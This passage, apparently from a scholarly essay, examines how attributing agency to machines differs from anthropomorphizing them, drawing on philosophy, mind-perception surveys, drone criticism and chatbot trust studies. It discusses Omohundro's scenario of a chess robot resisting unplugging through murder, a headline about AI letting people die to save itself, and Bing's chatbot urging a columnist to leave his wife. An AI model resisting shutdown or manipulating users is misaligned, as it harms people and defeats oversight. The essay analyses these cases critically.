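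Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, ties action to reasons but allows that machines can act. He defines an agent as a being whose behavior we can sometimes explain by its reasons as well as by its physical causes. We can explain a mosquito's bite only by its physical causes. He imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When asked why, it explains that its joints have begun to rust and that its mechanic has told it to stay away from water. Hooker argues that if its owner can routinely talk with it like this, she can rationally regard it as an agent, even if she could also work out everything it does from its program. On his view, the robot doesn't need emotions or other human traits to be an agent.

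Chatbots have since made this test look easier to pass than Hooker probably intended. A chatbot will readily give reasons for its behavior, but Timaite and Castelle point out that these after-the-fact explanations have a dubious connection to the earlier output. If the robot would have mentioned rust no matter what kept it from the sink, the rust doesn't explain the dirty dishes. Hooker's account can handle this because it requires a reason that actually explains the behavior. So a good conversation isn't enough, and someone has to check whether the robot washes the dishes once it has its rustproof coating.

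### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers often say "autonomous" where philosophers might say "agent", and their word also causes confusion. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, explain the engineering sense with a program that buys shares in the best available company. Its designers have specified how it compares companies, but two might tie. One version of the program then asks its user to choose. Another settles the tie itself, perhaps by taking the first company alphabetically or generating a random number.

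The second version is more autonomous. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that an artifact is autonomous when it determines its course of action at run time, without human intervention and in response to its environment. The trading program's course depends on the data it receives while running. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also runs without help, but it isn't autonomous in this sense, because its designer fixed every step when writing it. Autonomy also has degrees, so a sprinkler with a humidity sensor is more autonomous than one with a timer, because nobody has to turn it off after heavy rain.

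Johnson and Verdicchio describe human autonomy as the capacity to make decisions, to choose and to act, and they connect it with freedom and with being subject to moral rules. A person can keep a promise because she thinks she ought to. The sprinkler has nothing like this capacity, however good its sensor is. Adding a random number generator to the trading program would make it harder to predict, but no more able to choose what it buys.

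A few small changes of wording can lead from one meaning to the other. An engineer calls a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous because it computes its path from what its sensors detect. In the brochure, this becomes "it decides where to clean", which is still a fair summary. A reader of the brochure tells a friend that it makes its own decisions, and the friend asks what happens if it decides that it would rather not clean. They are now talking about a will, although nobody has lied and the vacuum cleaner hasn't changed.

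People more readily treat a machine as acting on its own when they can't predict what it will do. They buy autonomous machines so that they don't have to watch them, and then they don't know what the machines have encountered. In Johnson and Verdicchio's example, a robot waters all the gardens in a neighborhood, and an owner who doesn't see it in hers can't tell where it has gone. This is because she lacks information, but the robot may seem to be acting on its own, much as the runaway alarm clock Clocky seemed to have more of a mind when its owner couldn't program it.

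Timaite and Castelle compare definitions from the 1990s and find that engineers, too, disagreed about where a machine's goals must come from. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, didn't much mind who set the goal, as long as the system could work out how to reach it. The roboticist Tim Smithers wanted self-steering that comes from the system itself. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser wrote that an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", which sounds close to human autonomy, but they counted a thermostat as the simplest case.

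Johnson and Verdicchio accuse some experts of making the slide themselves. Their main example is AI researcher Steve Omohundro's scenario in which someone tries to unplug a chess-playing robot. Nothing in the robot's goal counts against murder, so it becomes a killer out of a "drive for self-protection". Johnson and Verdicchio object that self-protection comes naturally to animals, but a robot would have to get it from instructions people gave it. They add that a chess robot couldn't kill anyone unless somebody had equipped it with suitable sensors, moving parts and software.

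This criticism works better against Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests an animal that is afraid to die, than against his argument. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so a program that selects whatever leads to the most chess will select ways of staying plugged in, if it can find any. To do this, the program has to pursue a goal, but it doesn't need human freedom. The point about equipment is fair for a robot that can only move chess pieces. It is weaker for software that can operate a general-purpose computer, because nobody has to build in each harmful action separately.

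Human autonomy doesn't have to mean being ungovernable, either. Hooker notes that the Greek roots of "autonomy", "self" and "law", could describe a being that is a law unto itself, but he prefers to apply the word to a being that forms its own rules of action by reasoning. He argues that a machine autonomous in this sense would be ethical, because he thinks unethical behavior always rests on incoherent reasons. Most people who worry about autonomous machines have the ungovernable kind in mind. The vacuum cleaner is not autonomous in either sense.

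### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another, and sometimes to machines, within social relations, rather than a property of an individual thing. They think the accounts above are wrong to look for it in the machine, or at least in how well a description fits the machine. They cite an experiment with ChatGPT in which some participants ascribed agency to the chatbot and others did not, though all had used the same kind of system.

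They take their positive account from two linguistic anthropologists, Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behavior, design it to accomplish something, and anticipate how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, and having a right to do certain things and a duty to do others. All six definitions from the 1990s in their comparison include some flexibility, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any accountability, in the form of an expectation that an agent will return a favor.

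On this view, a researcher would ask who treats a system as an agent, in what setting, and who gains by it, rather than whether the system has agency or how much. Timaite and Castelle therefore regard talk of "increasingly agentic" AI as nonsensical. They also suspect that such talk is convenient for companies, which could blame an "agent" for failures they would otherwise have to answer for. They propose that society decide, through something like a license, what a system may do and who answers for it. California has already granted and revoked such permission for self-driving cars.

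The account is most convincing on answerability. A company is liable to a fine because lawmakers and courts treat it as something that can be, not because of anything inside it. The account also helps make sense of how people treat dogs. An owner who scolds her dog for stealing a sausage is in a way holding it accountable, while a court would deal only with her. It seems pointless to ask whether the dog is really answerable, apart from any household or court. Timaite and Castelle similarly ask whether a user would blame an AI agent for a failure, or give it a gift and expect something in return. Writing in 2025, they expected at least some of this to sound absurd.

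This view is much less convincing for the weaker senses of agency. If California revokes a self-driving car's permit, the car may no longer drive on public roads, but it can still steer around an obstacle in the company's parking lot. Flexibility seems to be partly a matter of fact, since whether something can control its own behavior depends on more than what people say about it.

A purely social account would also undermine the complaint about blame. If agency were only what people ascribe, a company that persuaded everyone to treat its chatbot as the agent would have made it the agent, and nobody could accuse the company of hiding anything. The accusation makes sense only if there are facts about who built, deployed and controlled the chatbot that people get wrong when they treat it as the agent. Timaite and Castelle clearly believe there are such facts. Their view therefore works best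 as an account of how people come to hold something answerable, alongside a separate inquiry into what the thing does and who directs it.

### Independent agency

To attribute independent agency to a machine is to suppose that it is pursuing a goal and that nobody who built, deployed or runs it is directing it. This is the sense of agency that matters for distinguishing attributing agency from anthropomorphizing, and it requires more than goal pursuit but less than answerability. It is close to the third sense, but without the freedom that "choosing" can suggest. Someone can think that a drone is hunting on its own without believing that it has a will, feels anything or should stand trial.

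The two parts of the claim need different evidence. Watching a machine adjust to obstacles may be enough to show that it is pursuing a goal, but it is rarely enough to show that nobody is directing it, as the case of the Kargu-2 in Libya illustrated. People were clearly directing the drone over Kabul. The intentional stance and Floridi and Sanders's three criteria are also least helpful on this second part, because a machine can count as an agent under either one whether or not people are directing it.

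Direction can take the same forms as control, and a machine may be free of one form but subject to others. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees is still directing it while she's on vacation. A passenger who gives a self-driving car an address directs where it goes but not which lane it uses. If she says the car took the back road by itself, she may well be right, since nobody told it which road to take. But if the car then blocks a stranger's driveway and she says it came there by itself, she is leaving out that she gave it the address.

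## Whether either can occur without the other

Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a scoring program has rated the applicant a poor risk. People at the bank bought the program and chose the cutoff score for refusals. Penny, the bank's chat assistant, tells the applicant the news. The table gives four ways of describing the refusal to the applicant.

| | No human qualities | Human qualities |
|---|---|---|
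| No independent agency | The bank turned you down because your score was below its cutoff. | Penny was so sorry to have to tell you that the bank had turned you down. |
| Independent agency | The system turned you down by itself, and nobody at the bank had any say. | Penny took a dislike to you and turned you down, and nobody at the bank could talk her round. |

If the applicant believes that Penny was sorry, she is wrong about a chat assistant, but she knows that the bank refused her and that she can complain to it. If she hears that the system refused her by itself, she may well conclude that there is nobody to complain to, even though she has no false belief about anyone's feelings.

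The Penny described as sorry does act, because it tells the applicant about the refusal. But the applicant's complaint is about the refusal itself, which that description attributes to the bank. People attribute agency for particular acts, so the same description can treat a machine as the source of a message and people as the source of the decision in it. Human qualities aren't tied to particular acts in this way, since if Penny can feel sorry about a loan, it can presumably feel sorry about other things too.

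### Dolls and CD players

Real cases fit the four combinations of anthropomorphism and agency less neatly than invented examples do. A child who thinks her doll hurts when it falls has given it a human quality but no agency. If she thinks the doll is afraid of the dark, she may have given it a goal as well, because fear usually comes with a wish to get away from something. But she doesn't expect the doll to act on that wish, so she turns on the lamp herself. Similarly, a patient whom illness has left unable to move can be frightened and want to get away without being able to act.

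The CD players that Wanenchak named in high school are harder to classify. An owner who calls her CD player Roger and thinks of him as shy has given him a human quality without treating him as the source of anything. But if a disc skips and she says that Roger is in one of his moods, she is using his personality to explain what the machine did, and so is treating it as the source of the skipping. Personality seems to be a borderline quality because it consists partly of tendencies to behave in certain ways. For example, it would be hard to recognize someone as shy if he never did or avoided anything.

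These cases count against Wanenchak's claim that agency is a crucial component of anthropomorphizing, if she meant that nobody can do one without the other. So do some of her own examples. Her essay at The Society Pages lists androids' faces among the human qualities people give to machines, and a machine can have a face without acting. The claim is more plausible as a generalization about stories, her main subject, because characters usually have to do something. Commander Data and D-Ron both do a great deal.

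### Trading programs and flags

The other half of her claim, that a thing can have agency without humanity, holds up better. Suppose a fund manager leaves a trading program running overnight and finds in the morning that it has sold her airline shares. She says that it sold them at three o'clock and that she has no idea why. She is treating the program as the source of the sale without supposing that it was nervous about airlines. If she said that it had panicked, she would be adding a feeling, and her colleagues would probably take this as a joke, though they wouldn't take her first statement as one.

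"The system flagged you" is less clear, because it may not attribute independent agency. A metal detector flags people carrying keys, but it pursues no goal. If a bank clerk uses the phrase and then says she'll look at the file herself, she is treating the flag as a signal to a person who remains in charge. If she says there is nothing she can do, she is treating the system as beyond anyone's direction, at least at that counter. Either way, she doesn't have to think that the system suspects the customer of anything.

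"The system" can also mean the whole arrangement of software, rules and staff. In that case the clerk is attributing agency to an organization with people in it, and she may be right.

### Thirteen characters and two dimensions

These cases show what a speaker can consistently mean, but not whether people distinguish feeling from acting when they think about minds. The best-known evidence on this is from 2007. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner) analyzed 2,399 online surveys from 2,040 respondents. Each survey asked about one mental capacity, such as feeling pain. The respondent compared 13 characters in 78 pairs and judged on a five-point scale which character in each pair had more of that capacity. The characters included a baby, a family dog, a frog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, the respondent and a robot called Kismet.

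Gray and colleagues analyzed ratings of 18 capacities using factor analysis, a technique for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together, and found two groups. The first, which they called experience, contained hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The second, which they called agency, contained self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

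Respondents rated adult humans high on both dimensions. According to the summary in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), they rated the robot low on experience and moderate on agency, and the dog high on experience and low on agency. They rated God high on agency and low on experience. So people readily imagine minds with much more of one than the other.

The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgments. One survey asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the 13 characters, the answers correlated strongly with agency (r = 0.82) and weakly with experience (r = 0.22). Another survey asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated strongly with experience (r = 0.85) and weakly with agency (r = 0.26). Gray and colleagues connected these results to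 an old distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them.

The dimensions overlapped more than this suggests. Experience accounted for 88 percent of the variance in the ratings and agency for 8 percent, which suggests that characters rated higher on one capacity were usually rated higher on most others. Several capacities were also related almost equally to both dimensions. The *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) lists each capacity's loadings, which measure how closely it is related to each dimension. Personality had a loading of .72 on experience and .68 on agency, so the survey doesn't settle where Roger's shyness belongs either.

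Kismet was also the only machine, and part of its moderate agency rating may reflect how it was described to respondents. They read that it was a "sociable" robot that could perceive people's social signals and send its own through gaze, expression and babbling. Communication and emotion recognition both counted toward the agency rating.

The biggest difficulty is that this dimension of agency isn't the same as acting on one's own. A dog chasing a squirrel acts without direction, but the dog scored low because people don't think dogs are very good at planning or morality. A soldier carrying out orders would presumably score high on both, although someone else is directing him. The survey had no question about whether anyone was directing Kismet. Experience isn't the same as human likeness either, since it includes hunger, which many animals feel. The survey therefore supports the narrower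 conclusion that people can think of a mind as good at planning and poor at feeling, or the reverse.

### A robot's face and a computer's fear

Two of the same researchers, Gray and Wegner (2012), later tested in *Feeling robots and human zombies* whether people also attribute agency to a machine that has a humanlike face or a capacity to feel. They showed passersby in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 12-second video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot. Some saw its face, and others saw it from behind, with only its wiring and electrical parts visible. The passersby then rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether Kaspar could feel pain and fear, and whether it could plan actions and exercise self-control.

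People who saw the face rated the robot's capacity to feel at 1.71 on average, compared with 1.30 for those who saw the wiring. They rated its agency at 1.87, compared with 2.00, a difference too small to be evidence of an effect. The people who saw the face also found the robot more unsettling. All these ratings were low, and the experimenters knew which video each person was watching, which might have affected the answers. The questions about agency were narrow and didn't cover a sense of right and wrong, which people in other research attributed to robots based on their faces.

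Their next experiment removed the face. Each of 45 people read one of three descriptions of a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. The first described it as a normal computer, only much more powerful. The second said that it could plan ahead, control itself and act independently, and the third said that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. The table shows the average ratings on the same 5-point scale.

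| Description of the computer | Perceived agency | Perceived experience | Unease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal but powerful | 1.83 | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| Able to plan and act | 3.97 | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| Able to feel | 1.83 | 4.53 | 3.27 |

People who read that a computer could plan agreed that it could, but they didn't conclude that it could also feel. Those who read that it could feel hunger and fear didn't think it any better at planning or self-control than the ordinary computer, so for these readers a capacity for fear didn't imply agency. Each group had only about 15 people, though, and they may have assumed that the short description listed everything the computer could do.

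*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) mentions a similar finding. People attributed more emotional capacities to robots with social jobs than to those with economic jobs, but not more cognitive capacities.

The table also shows that people were unsettled by a computer that could feel. A computer that planned and acted independently was hardly more unsettling than an ordinary one. In a final experiment, Gray and Wegner described a man to 44 people and found that a lack of feeling made them uneasy. A man who couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear got an average unease rating of 2.88, while a man who couldn't plan or set goals got 1.98, about the same as a normal man. Gray and Wegner concluded that people see experience as fundamental to humans and fundamentally lacking in machines.

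If they are right, attributing feelings to a machine goes against common beliefs about machines in a way that attributing agency to it doesn't. This would also help explain why the fund manager's colleagues would laugh only at the panic. But the experiments are old, and attitudes may have changed. In 2012, one of Gray and Wegner's examples of an unnerving machine was a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions, which was still hypothetical. More recent findings on chatbots vary widely. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* cites one study in which people rated chatbots' emotional capacity about the same as a rock's, and another suggesting that a majority may see AI as having real mental states or even consciousness.

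### Body, heart and mind

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argue in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that the 2007 survey didn't show how people divide up the mind. Each respondent compared many characters on a single capacity, so someone judging joy never had to consider how joy relates to planning. The two dimensions might therefore describe how people think dogs, robots and gods differ, but not which capacities people think belong together.

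Weisman and colleagues instead asked people to rate a single entity on 40 capacities. In the first study, 405 people rated either a beetle or a robot. In the last, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, ranging from a stapler to a human adult. In all four studies the capacities fell into three groups, which they called body, heart and mind. Body included hunger, pain and fear. Heart included guilt, pride, self-restraint and telling right from wrong. Mind included seeing, remembering, making choices and working toward a goal. Neither experience nor agency appeared as a group. But when they repeated the original survey with 248 people, they found its two dimensions again, so the difference seems to come from the task.

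The researchers were surprised that participants' judgments about free will grouped with those about hunger and pain rather than those about making choices. They suggest that "free will" may mean something simpler in everyday speech than in philosophy, such as starting to move without an outside cause. This is close to one part of independent agency, that nobody is directing the thing. Judgments about the other part, pursuing a goal, grouped with those about seeing and remembering. Participants thought robots were quite capable of seeing but denied that they have free will.

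This suggests that people can easily think of a machine as working toward a goal without attributing feelings to it, but perhaps less easily think of it as starting its own behavior without doing so. Even then, hunger and pain are not especially human, so a machine that seems to start its own behavior may strike people as alive rather than as a person.

The grouping may also partly result from comparing beetles with robots. In the first study, the capacity for computation was strongly negatively related to the body group, as it would be if people thought that robots compute and beetles don't. Free will and hunger could have grouped together only because people attributed both more readily to the beetle. With 21 entities, free will still loaded on the body group, but less strongly (.60 instead of .71).

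In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) also found three dimensions, though not quite the same ones. In his first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, including a large company, a city council and the most advanced robot of 2050. Hunger, pain and joy formed one dimension, which he called affect. What Gray and colleagues had called agency split into two dimensions. He called one moral and mental regulation, which covered planning, deliberating, choosing and having obligations, and the other reality interaction, which covered perceiving, remembering and communicating. The split was not complete, since these two dimensions correlated at .42 when he allowed them to be related. He found much the same structure in larger online samples.

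The surveys therefore group choosing with different capacities. Weisman and colleagues found that "making choices" went with seeing and "having free will" went with hunger, while Malle found that choosing went with morality. So we can't tell from these surveys what people think agency consists of. However, *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, a later study of how people think about children's minds, points out that all three research groups found a division between bodily sensation and the more cognitive and agentic parts of mental life. That division is enough to distinguish the doll that feels pain from the program that sells shares.

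### The argument that agency is always human

Someone could accept all this and still deny that agency can come without human qualities. People may separate planning from feeling, but planning is something humans do too. When Gray and Wegner asked 28 people how well various mental terms characterize typical humans and computers, the terms for agency fitted humans even better than the terms for experience did. The argument might go like this:

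1. People get their idea of acting from their own case, from deciding to do something and then doing it.
2. When they say that something else acts, they apply this idea to it.
3. To apply an idea that comes from being human to something that isn't human is to anthropomorphize it.

Anyone who attributes agency to a machine would then be anthropomorphizing it. The sentence saying that the system turned the applicant down by itself would implicitly attribute a human quality to the system, even though it mentions no feelings.

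Some work in psychology, including the three-factor theory of why people anthropomorphize, supports the claim that people start from their own case. Freire and colleagues also suggest that the ability to attribute similar minds to others helped a very social species predict behavior and cooperate.

### Why critics of AI talk use one word

Many people do put both acts under one name, though usually for a more practical reason. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) lists several kinds of anthropomorphizing language, including words for thought and emotion, such as "understand" or "ignore", and language that treats the system as "an agent in its own right". Bender and Inie object to such language because it hides the actions and accountability of the people who build and use these systems. Their examples include "ChatGPT helps the students" and "AI systems need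 more and more power every year".

The example about power is odd, because a refrigerator needs power too and nobody anthropomorphizes it by saying so. If the sentence has a fault, its fault is leaving out the companies that decide how many data centers to build and how heavily to use them. So the example supports Bender and Inie's complaint about accountability much better than it supports their use of the word "anthropomorphizing".

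Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) use the word in a similar way in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. They say that people anthropomorphize generative AI when they talk as if it were autonomous or had consciousness or intent. They argue that talk of sentience implies that the systems are autonomous and responsible, which draws attention away from the developers. They want the law to treat chatbots as products and make developers liable for the harm these products cause.

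For this purpose it makes sense to group the two together. One of the headlines they criticize, "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself", suggests both that the machine has a self and that it is out of control. The same companies may also benefit from both suggestions. But two different acts can have the same effect, and it is not clear that talk of sentience always implies autonomy. The people who read about a computer with hunger and fear did not think it was any better at planning, although Gray and Wegner didn't ask them whether it would be responsible for anything.

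Using one name for both acts can also undermine the critics' own advice. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji recommend replacing "The chatbot changed its mind" with "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs". The new sentence no longer implies that the chatbot has a mind, but it still presents the chatbot as the agent and doesn't mention the company. Bender and Inie object to "the model creates realistic video", so they would presumably object to this sentence too. A writer could follow the recommendation, remove every human quality from an article and still leave out everyone responsible.

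Researchers sometimes combine the two in their definitions. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, examines an "agency-oriented form of anthropomorphism", which means perceiving a system as having humanlike capacities to understand, anticipate and plan. Because "humanlike" is part of this definition, the study can't show whether someone could see a translation system as planning in an unhumanlike way. Freire and colleagues also include agency in their definition of anthropomorphism, but only as one of several "human-like properties". They use a separate term, "agentic tool", for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people supply its objectives. By their definitions, a person can therefore recognize one kind of machine agency without anthropomorphizing the machine.

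### Deer, companies and a household robot

The weakest step in the argument that agency is always human is the inference from an idea's origin to its meaning. People probably learn what "heavy" means partly through the effort of lifting things, but they don't attribute effort to a boulder when they call it heavy. Similarly, someone could learn what pursuing a goal is by doing it herself, and then notice that a spider or a trading program does it too.

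People also probably don't always start from their own case. Freire and colleagues describe the psychologist Justin Barrett's theory that humans have an overactive tendency to detect agents, which was useful because mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator is much less dangerous than missing a real one. Barrett uses the theory to explain anthropomorphism, but the example fits agency better. Someone who hears a rustle and thinks of a bear has attributed agency to the bush, or to something in it, without imagining anything human. A deer runs from the same rustle, though it has no idea of human agency to project. Research on infants also supports this. According to Malle, self-started movement, responses to what the infant does, and eyes are enough to convince infants that something is an agent.

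A defender of the argument could reply that people also think of the bear as a kind of simplified human, and perhaps they sometimes do. But if every attribution of a goal to an animal counts as anthropomorphizing, we can no longer use the word to identify people who think the animal is like a human, and we would need another word for the child who thinks the bear is lonely.

Companies are another example. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (Waytz, Gray and colleagues, 2010) quotes the four dissenting justices in Citizens United, a U.S. Supreme Court case about corporate speech, who wrote that corporations have "no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires". Citizens United was itself a corporation and had brought the case, so the justices could deny that it had any feelings or thoughts without denying that it had sued. This shows that we can treat something as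 an agent without giving it feelings of its own. The example is less helpful for machines because the people inside a company do its thinking, so it doesn't show that the company's agency is independent of humans.

Hooker says that the owner of the rusting household robot in his example is not anthropomorphizing it by treating it as an agent, because agency requires reasons but no human traits. He thinks a truly autonomous robot would have a claim to respect, so its owner would be wrong to throw it away when she wanted a new one. But he doubts that machines are similar enough to sentient living beings for people to owe them sympathy or any concern for their welfare.

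However, Hooker's choice of agent makes his case harder to defend. A robot that can discuss its mechanic's advice is much more like a person than a spider is, and some people would say that giving reasons is one of the most human things anyone can do. His argument works if "human qualities" means feelings, but not if it includes reasoning. Independent agency is a safer basis for the case because it doesn't require a machine to explain itself.

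The opposing argument still has some force for the stronger senses of agency. If the applicant says the system ought to be ashamed of refusing her, she is treating it as something that could understand what it did and feel bad about it, as well as pursue a goal. Her only models for that kind of understanding and feeling are people.

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, list humanlikeness, agency and selfhood separately. They use these to sort machines into four levels according to what the machines claim about themselves through their design and words:

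- Level 0 machines claim neither humanlikeness nor agency. Examples are robot vacuum cleaners and drones that don't speak.
- Level 1 machines have humanlike features but remind people that they are only machines.
- Level 2 machines may say "I" and suggest that they have aims of their own.
- Level 3 machines also claim a self, with emotions or a lasting identity.

Level 1 covers human qualities without agency, and Babel and colleagues think it should be the standard for most applications. But each level adds to the one below, so the scale has no place for a machine presented as having agency but not as humanlike. That omission is understandable in a framework about humanlike design, since a faceless program isn't presented as a person. Still, a plain letter from the bank, sent in place of Penny's message and saying that the system had turned the applicant down by itself, would fit none of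 the four levels. The applicant would also learn less from it about who had refused her than she did from the apologetic Penny.

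## What blurring the line between human and machine does

An applicant who believes that Penny was sorry about her loan has slightly blurred the line between human and machine. Wanenchak, following Donna Haraway, thought that blurring this line could reveal something about people. Since then, psychologists have mostly looked for drawbacks and have found some.

### Haraway's border

In "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), Haraway wrote that in Western science and politics the relation between organism and machine "has been a border war", a passage Chandler quotes in *A Drone Manifesto*. A cyborg combines the two, such as a person whose heartbeat depends on a pacemaker. People defend the border because they want something to be purely human, much as they want firm borders between men and women or between public and private life. Haraway thought that these categories had never been pure, and that politics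 should start from the mixtures.

Wanenchak calls her own argument "Haraway-like", but she is writing about treating machines as humanlike, while Haraway's argument is about people being joined to machines. Either can happen without the other. A pacemaker is joined to a patient but is nothing like a person. Someone who names a CD player Roger is treating it like a person, although it isn't joined to anyone. Haraway's argument is strong for joining, because people depend on machines to see, hear and stay alive. It gives much less support to the claim that treating a machine as humanlike exposes a lie about humanity.

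Treating a machine as a living thing can even hide the people who operate it. Chandler's example is the Firebee, a jet-powered target drone that its manufacturer, Ryan Aeronautical, introduced in its company magazine in 1953 as "The Bee with an Electronic Brain". The article called the control box the "push button heart" of the project, and a press caption compared the drone leaving its "mother" plane to a released parasite. The article mentioned a control stick and men on the ground who tracked the drone, but it described the Firebee in flight as responding to "ghostlike controls that may be miles away". This language blurs the line between organism and machine and makes the operator harder to see, though it isn't quite anthropomorphism, because bees and parasites aren't human.

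Chandler's remedy draws further on Haraway. Chandler argues that a drone is itself a cyborg because it flies only when people and equipment work together. In her view, critics should study those connections instead of defending the human against the machine. She also repeats Haraway's warning that the cyborg was a product of the Cold War military industry, so mixing human and machine is not always good.

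### Machines that want to be human

In stories, machines often blur the line themselves. Wanenchak's essay at The Society Pages describes a machine that wants to be human as anthropomorphizing itself. She repeats a common observation that such stories express a parent's anxiety that their child will one day replace them. The stories also calm this anxiety, because a machine like Commander Data always falls short of being human.

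The idea of a spectrum between human and machine, along which things move both ways, was meant to avoid ranking humans above machines. Wanenchak notices that even stories that blur the line usually move things toward the human end. In these stories, a robot that learns to love has improved, while a person who stops feeling has something wrong with him. A drone moves toward the human end when someone gives it a name and a temper, and a warehouse worker moves toward the machine end when a wristband times and guides her every movement. The worker's case suggests that moving toward the machine end isn't always liberating.

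The spectrum also has only one dimension, but the surveys of mind perception suggest that people judge whether something can feel separately from whether it can plan. If so, a chess program that plans better than any human and feels nothing has no obvious place on the spectrum.

Stories about Data comfort people partly because their writers meant them to. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. It also said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose knew that he was talking to a chatbot, but the conversation left him "deeply unsettled", according to *Machine without a ghost* (Dean, 2026), an article for the Ethics Centre in Australia. The chatbot's talk of wanting to be alive did nothing to reassure him of humanity's place at the top. One reason may be that Data wants to join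 humanity, whereas the chatbot's text was mostly about getting free of it.

### What a drone wants and needs

Greene gives a more practical defense of blurring. He is answering the geographer Derek Gregory, who complained that critics of drone warfare were "unduly preoccupied" with the drone itself and virtually ignored everything around it. James Bridle, an artist who posted satellite images of strike locations on Instagram, also hoped the conversation could go beyond "weird sexy planes". If they are right, a blog about a wisecracking drone makes the distraction worse.

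Greene replies by asking what a drone needs. His main example is the strike that killed Momina Bibi, a 67-year-old grandmother, in a field in North Waziristan, Pakistan. The U.S. military had given no official reason for the strike, so his account is partly a reconstruction. American intelligence agencies intercept phone data and store it in server farms in Utah. Launching a pair of drones takes at least 59 people. A satellite link connects the aircraft to a base in Germany, and 43 people in Nevada fly them and support the flight. Another 83, in Qatar and the United States, study the video and advise the pilots. A military lawyer validates the target and a commander gives the order to fire. Greene puts the total at 185 people. He identified them by starting from the aircraft, which Gregory wanted critics to stop focusing on.

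Greene also asks what a drone wants, and answers that it wants the war on terror. Drones are designed to follow individual people for days in places where sending troops would be politically risky, and the war creates steady demand for this. D-Ron is always looking for new work, such as bombing Iran or policing American protesters, and Greene connects this to the industry's lobbying for more military spending and a bigger role on the Mexican border. The industry disliked the word "drone" so much that the Wi-Fi password at its 2013 trade show was "DONTSAYDRONES".

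The political theorist Jane Bennett calls this method strategic anthropomorphism, which means deliberately and naively treating a thing as a person to reveal what people would otherwise miss. People do this when they say "if these walls could talk", without expecting the walls to talk. Bennett accepts that it risks encouraging superstition, but thinks it can also make people feel less superior to the things around them.

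Greene answers Gregory convincingly about what a machine needs, but asking that question is hardly anthropomorphic, since a mechanic asks it about an engine. Anyone could count the 185 people without giving the drone a personality, and Greene's figures come from journalists and scholars who had investigated those people directly.

Greene's question about wants depends on anthropomorphism, and it is riskier. Someone who reads that the drone wants a war could easily overlook the companies that want to sell more drones and the officials who want to use them. Wanenchak found the same fault with talk of a drone's agency. Greene sees the danger and says that his approach doesn't excuse humans by blaming an independent machine. He follows Bennett in caring more about responding to harm than about identifying objects to blame, but Bibi's family might reasonably care a good deal about who gave the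 order.

Greene also has no evidence about what readers of *Texts from Drone* learned from it. His article shows that a scholar can use a joke about a drone to organize an investigation, but not that the joke makes the network visible to its audience.

### Confidence in a chatbot

The most obvious risk of blurring the line is that people will trust a machine too much. Dean worries that someone who thinks a chatbot has a conscience will trust it as they would a principled person. This is plausible, but the available evidence suggests that people trust a chatbot's advice for a different reason.

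Freire and colleagues describe a preregistered study of ChatGPT by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming. Participants who thought that ChatGPT had more knowledge, memory and reasoning ability were more likely to take its advice. Those who attributed more emotion and feeling to it were slightly less likely to take its advice, and attributing consciousness to it wasn't associated with taking more advice. So people seem to rely on a chatbot because they think it is intelligent, and thinking that it has feelings may make them a little more cautious. But the study didn't establish cause, and people who had already received good advice from ChatGPT may have concluded that it was intelligent.

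The same review describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants, who could consult an AI assistant while solving reasoning problems. They varied whether the assistant's answers were right. Accurate advice improved people's scores, while faulty advice lowered them below those of people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an answer with little scrutiny and let it replace their own judgment.

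This is good evidence that people can trust AI advice too much, but weak evidence about the effects of blurring the line between human and machine, because Shaw and Nave didn't vary how humanlike the assistant seemed. People might accept answers just as readily from a plain text box. If so, giving the assistant a duller personality wouldn't make them check its answers.

### One-sided attachment

The evidence on attachment relates more closely to human likeness. When OpenAI researchers tested GPT-4o's voice mode, they heard users tell it things like "This is our last day together." Freire and colleagues also report a study by Hu and colleagues, who surveyed and interviewed users of a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or partner. Users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike and more personalized to them were more emotionally attached to it. Trust in the chatbot and a sense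 of control over it appeared to explain part of the link.

This association could run either way, since people may come to see a chatbot as more humanlike because they are attached to it. People can also become attached without anthropomorphizing at all, as they do to pets. Laestadius and colleagues found patterns of emotional dependence in 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit community for users of Replika, another companion chatbot. The posts show that such dependence exists but not how common it is, because people who post about their mental health in a Replika forum aren't typical users.

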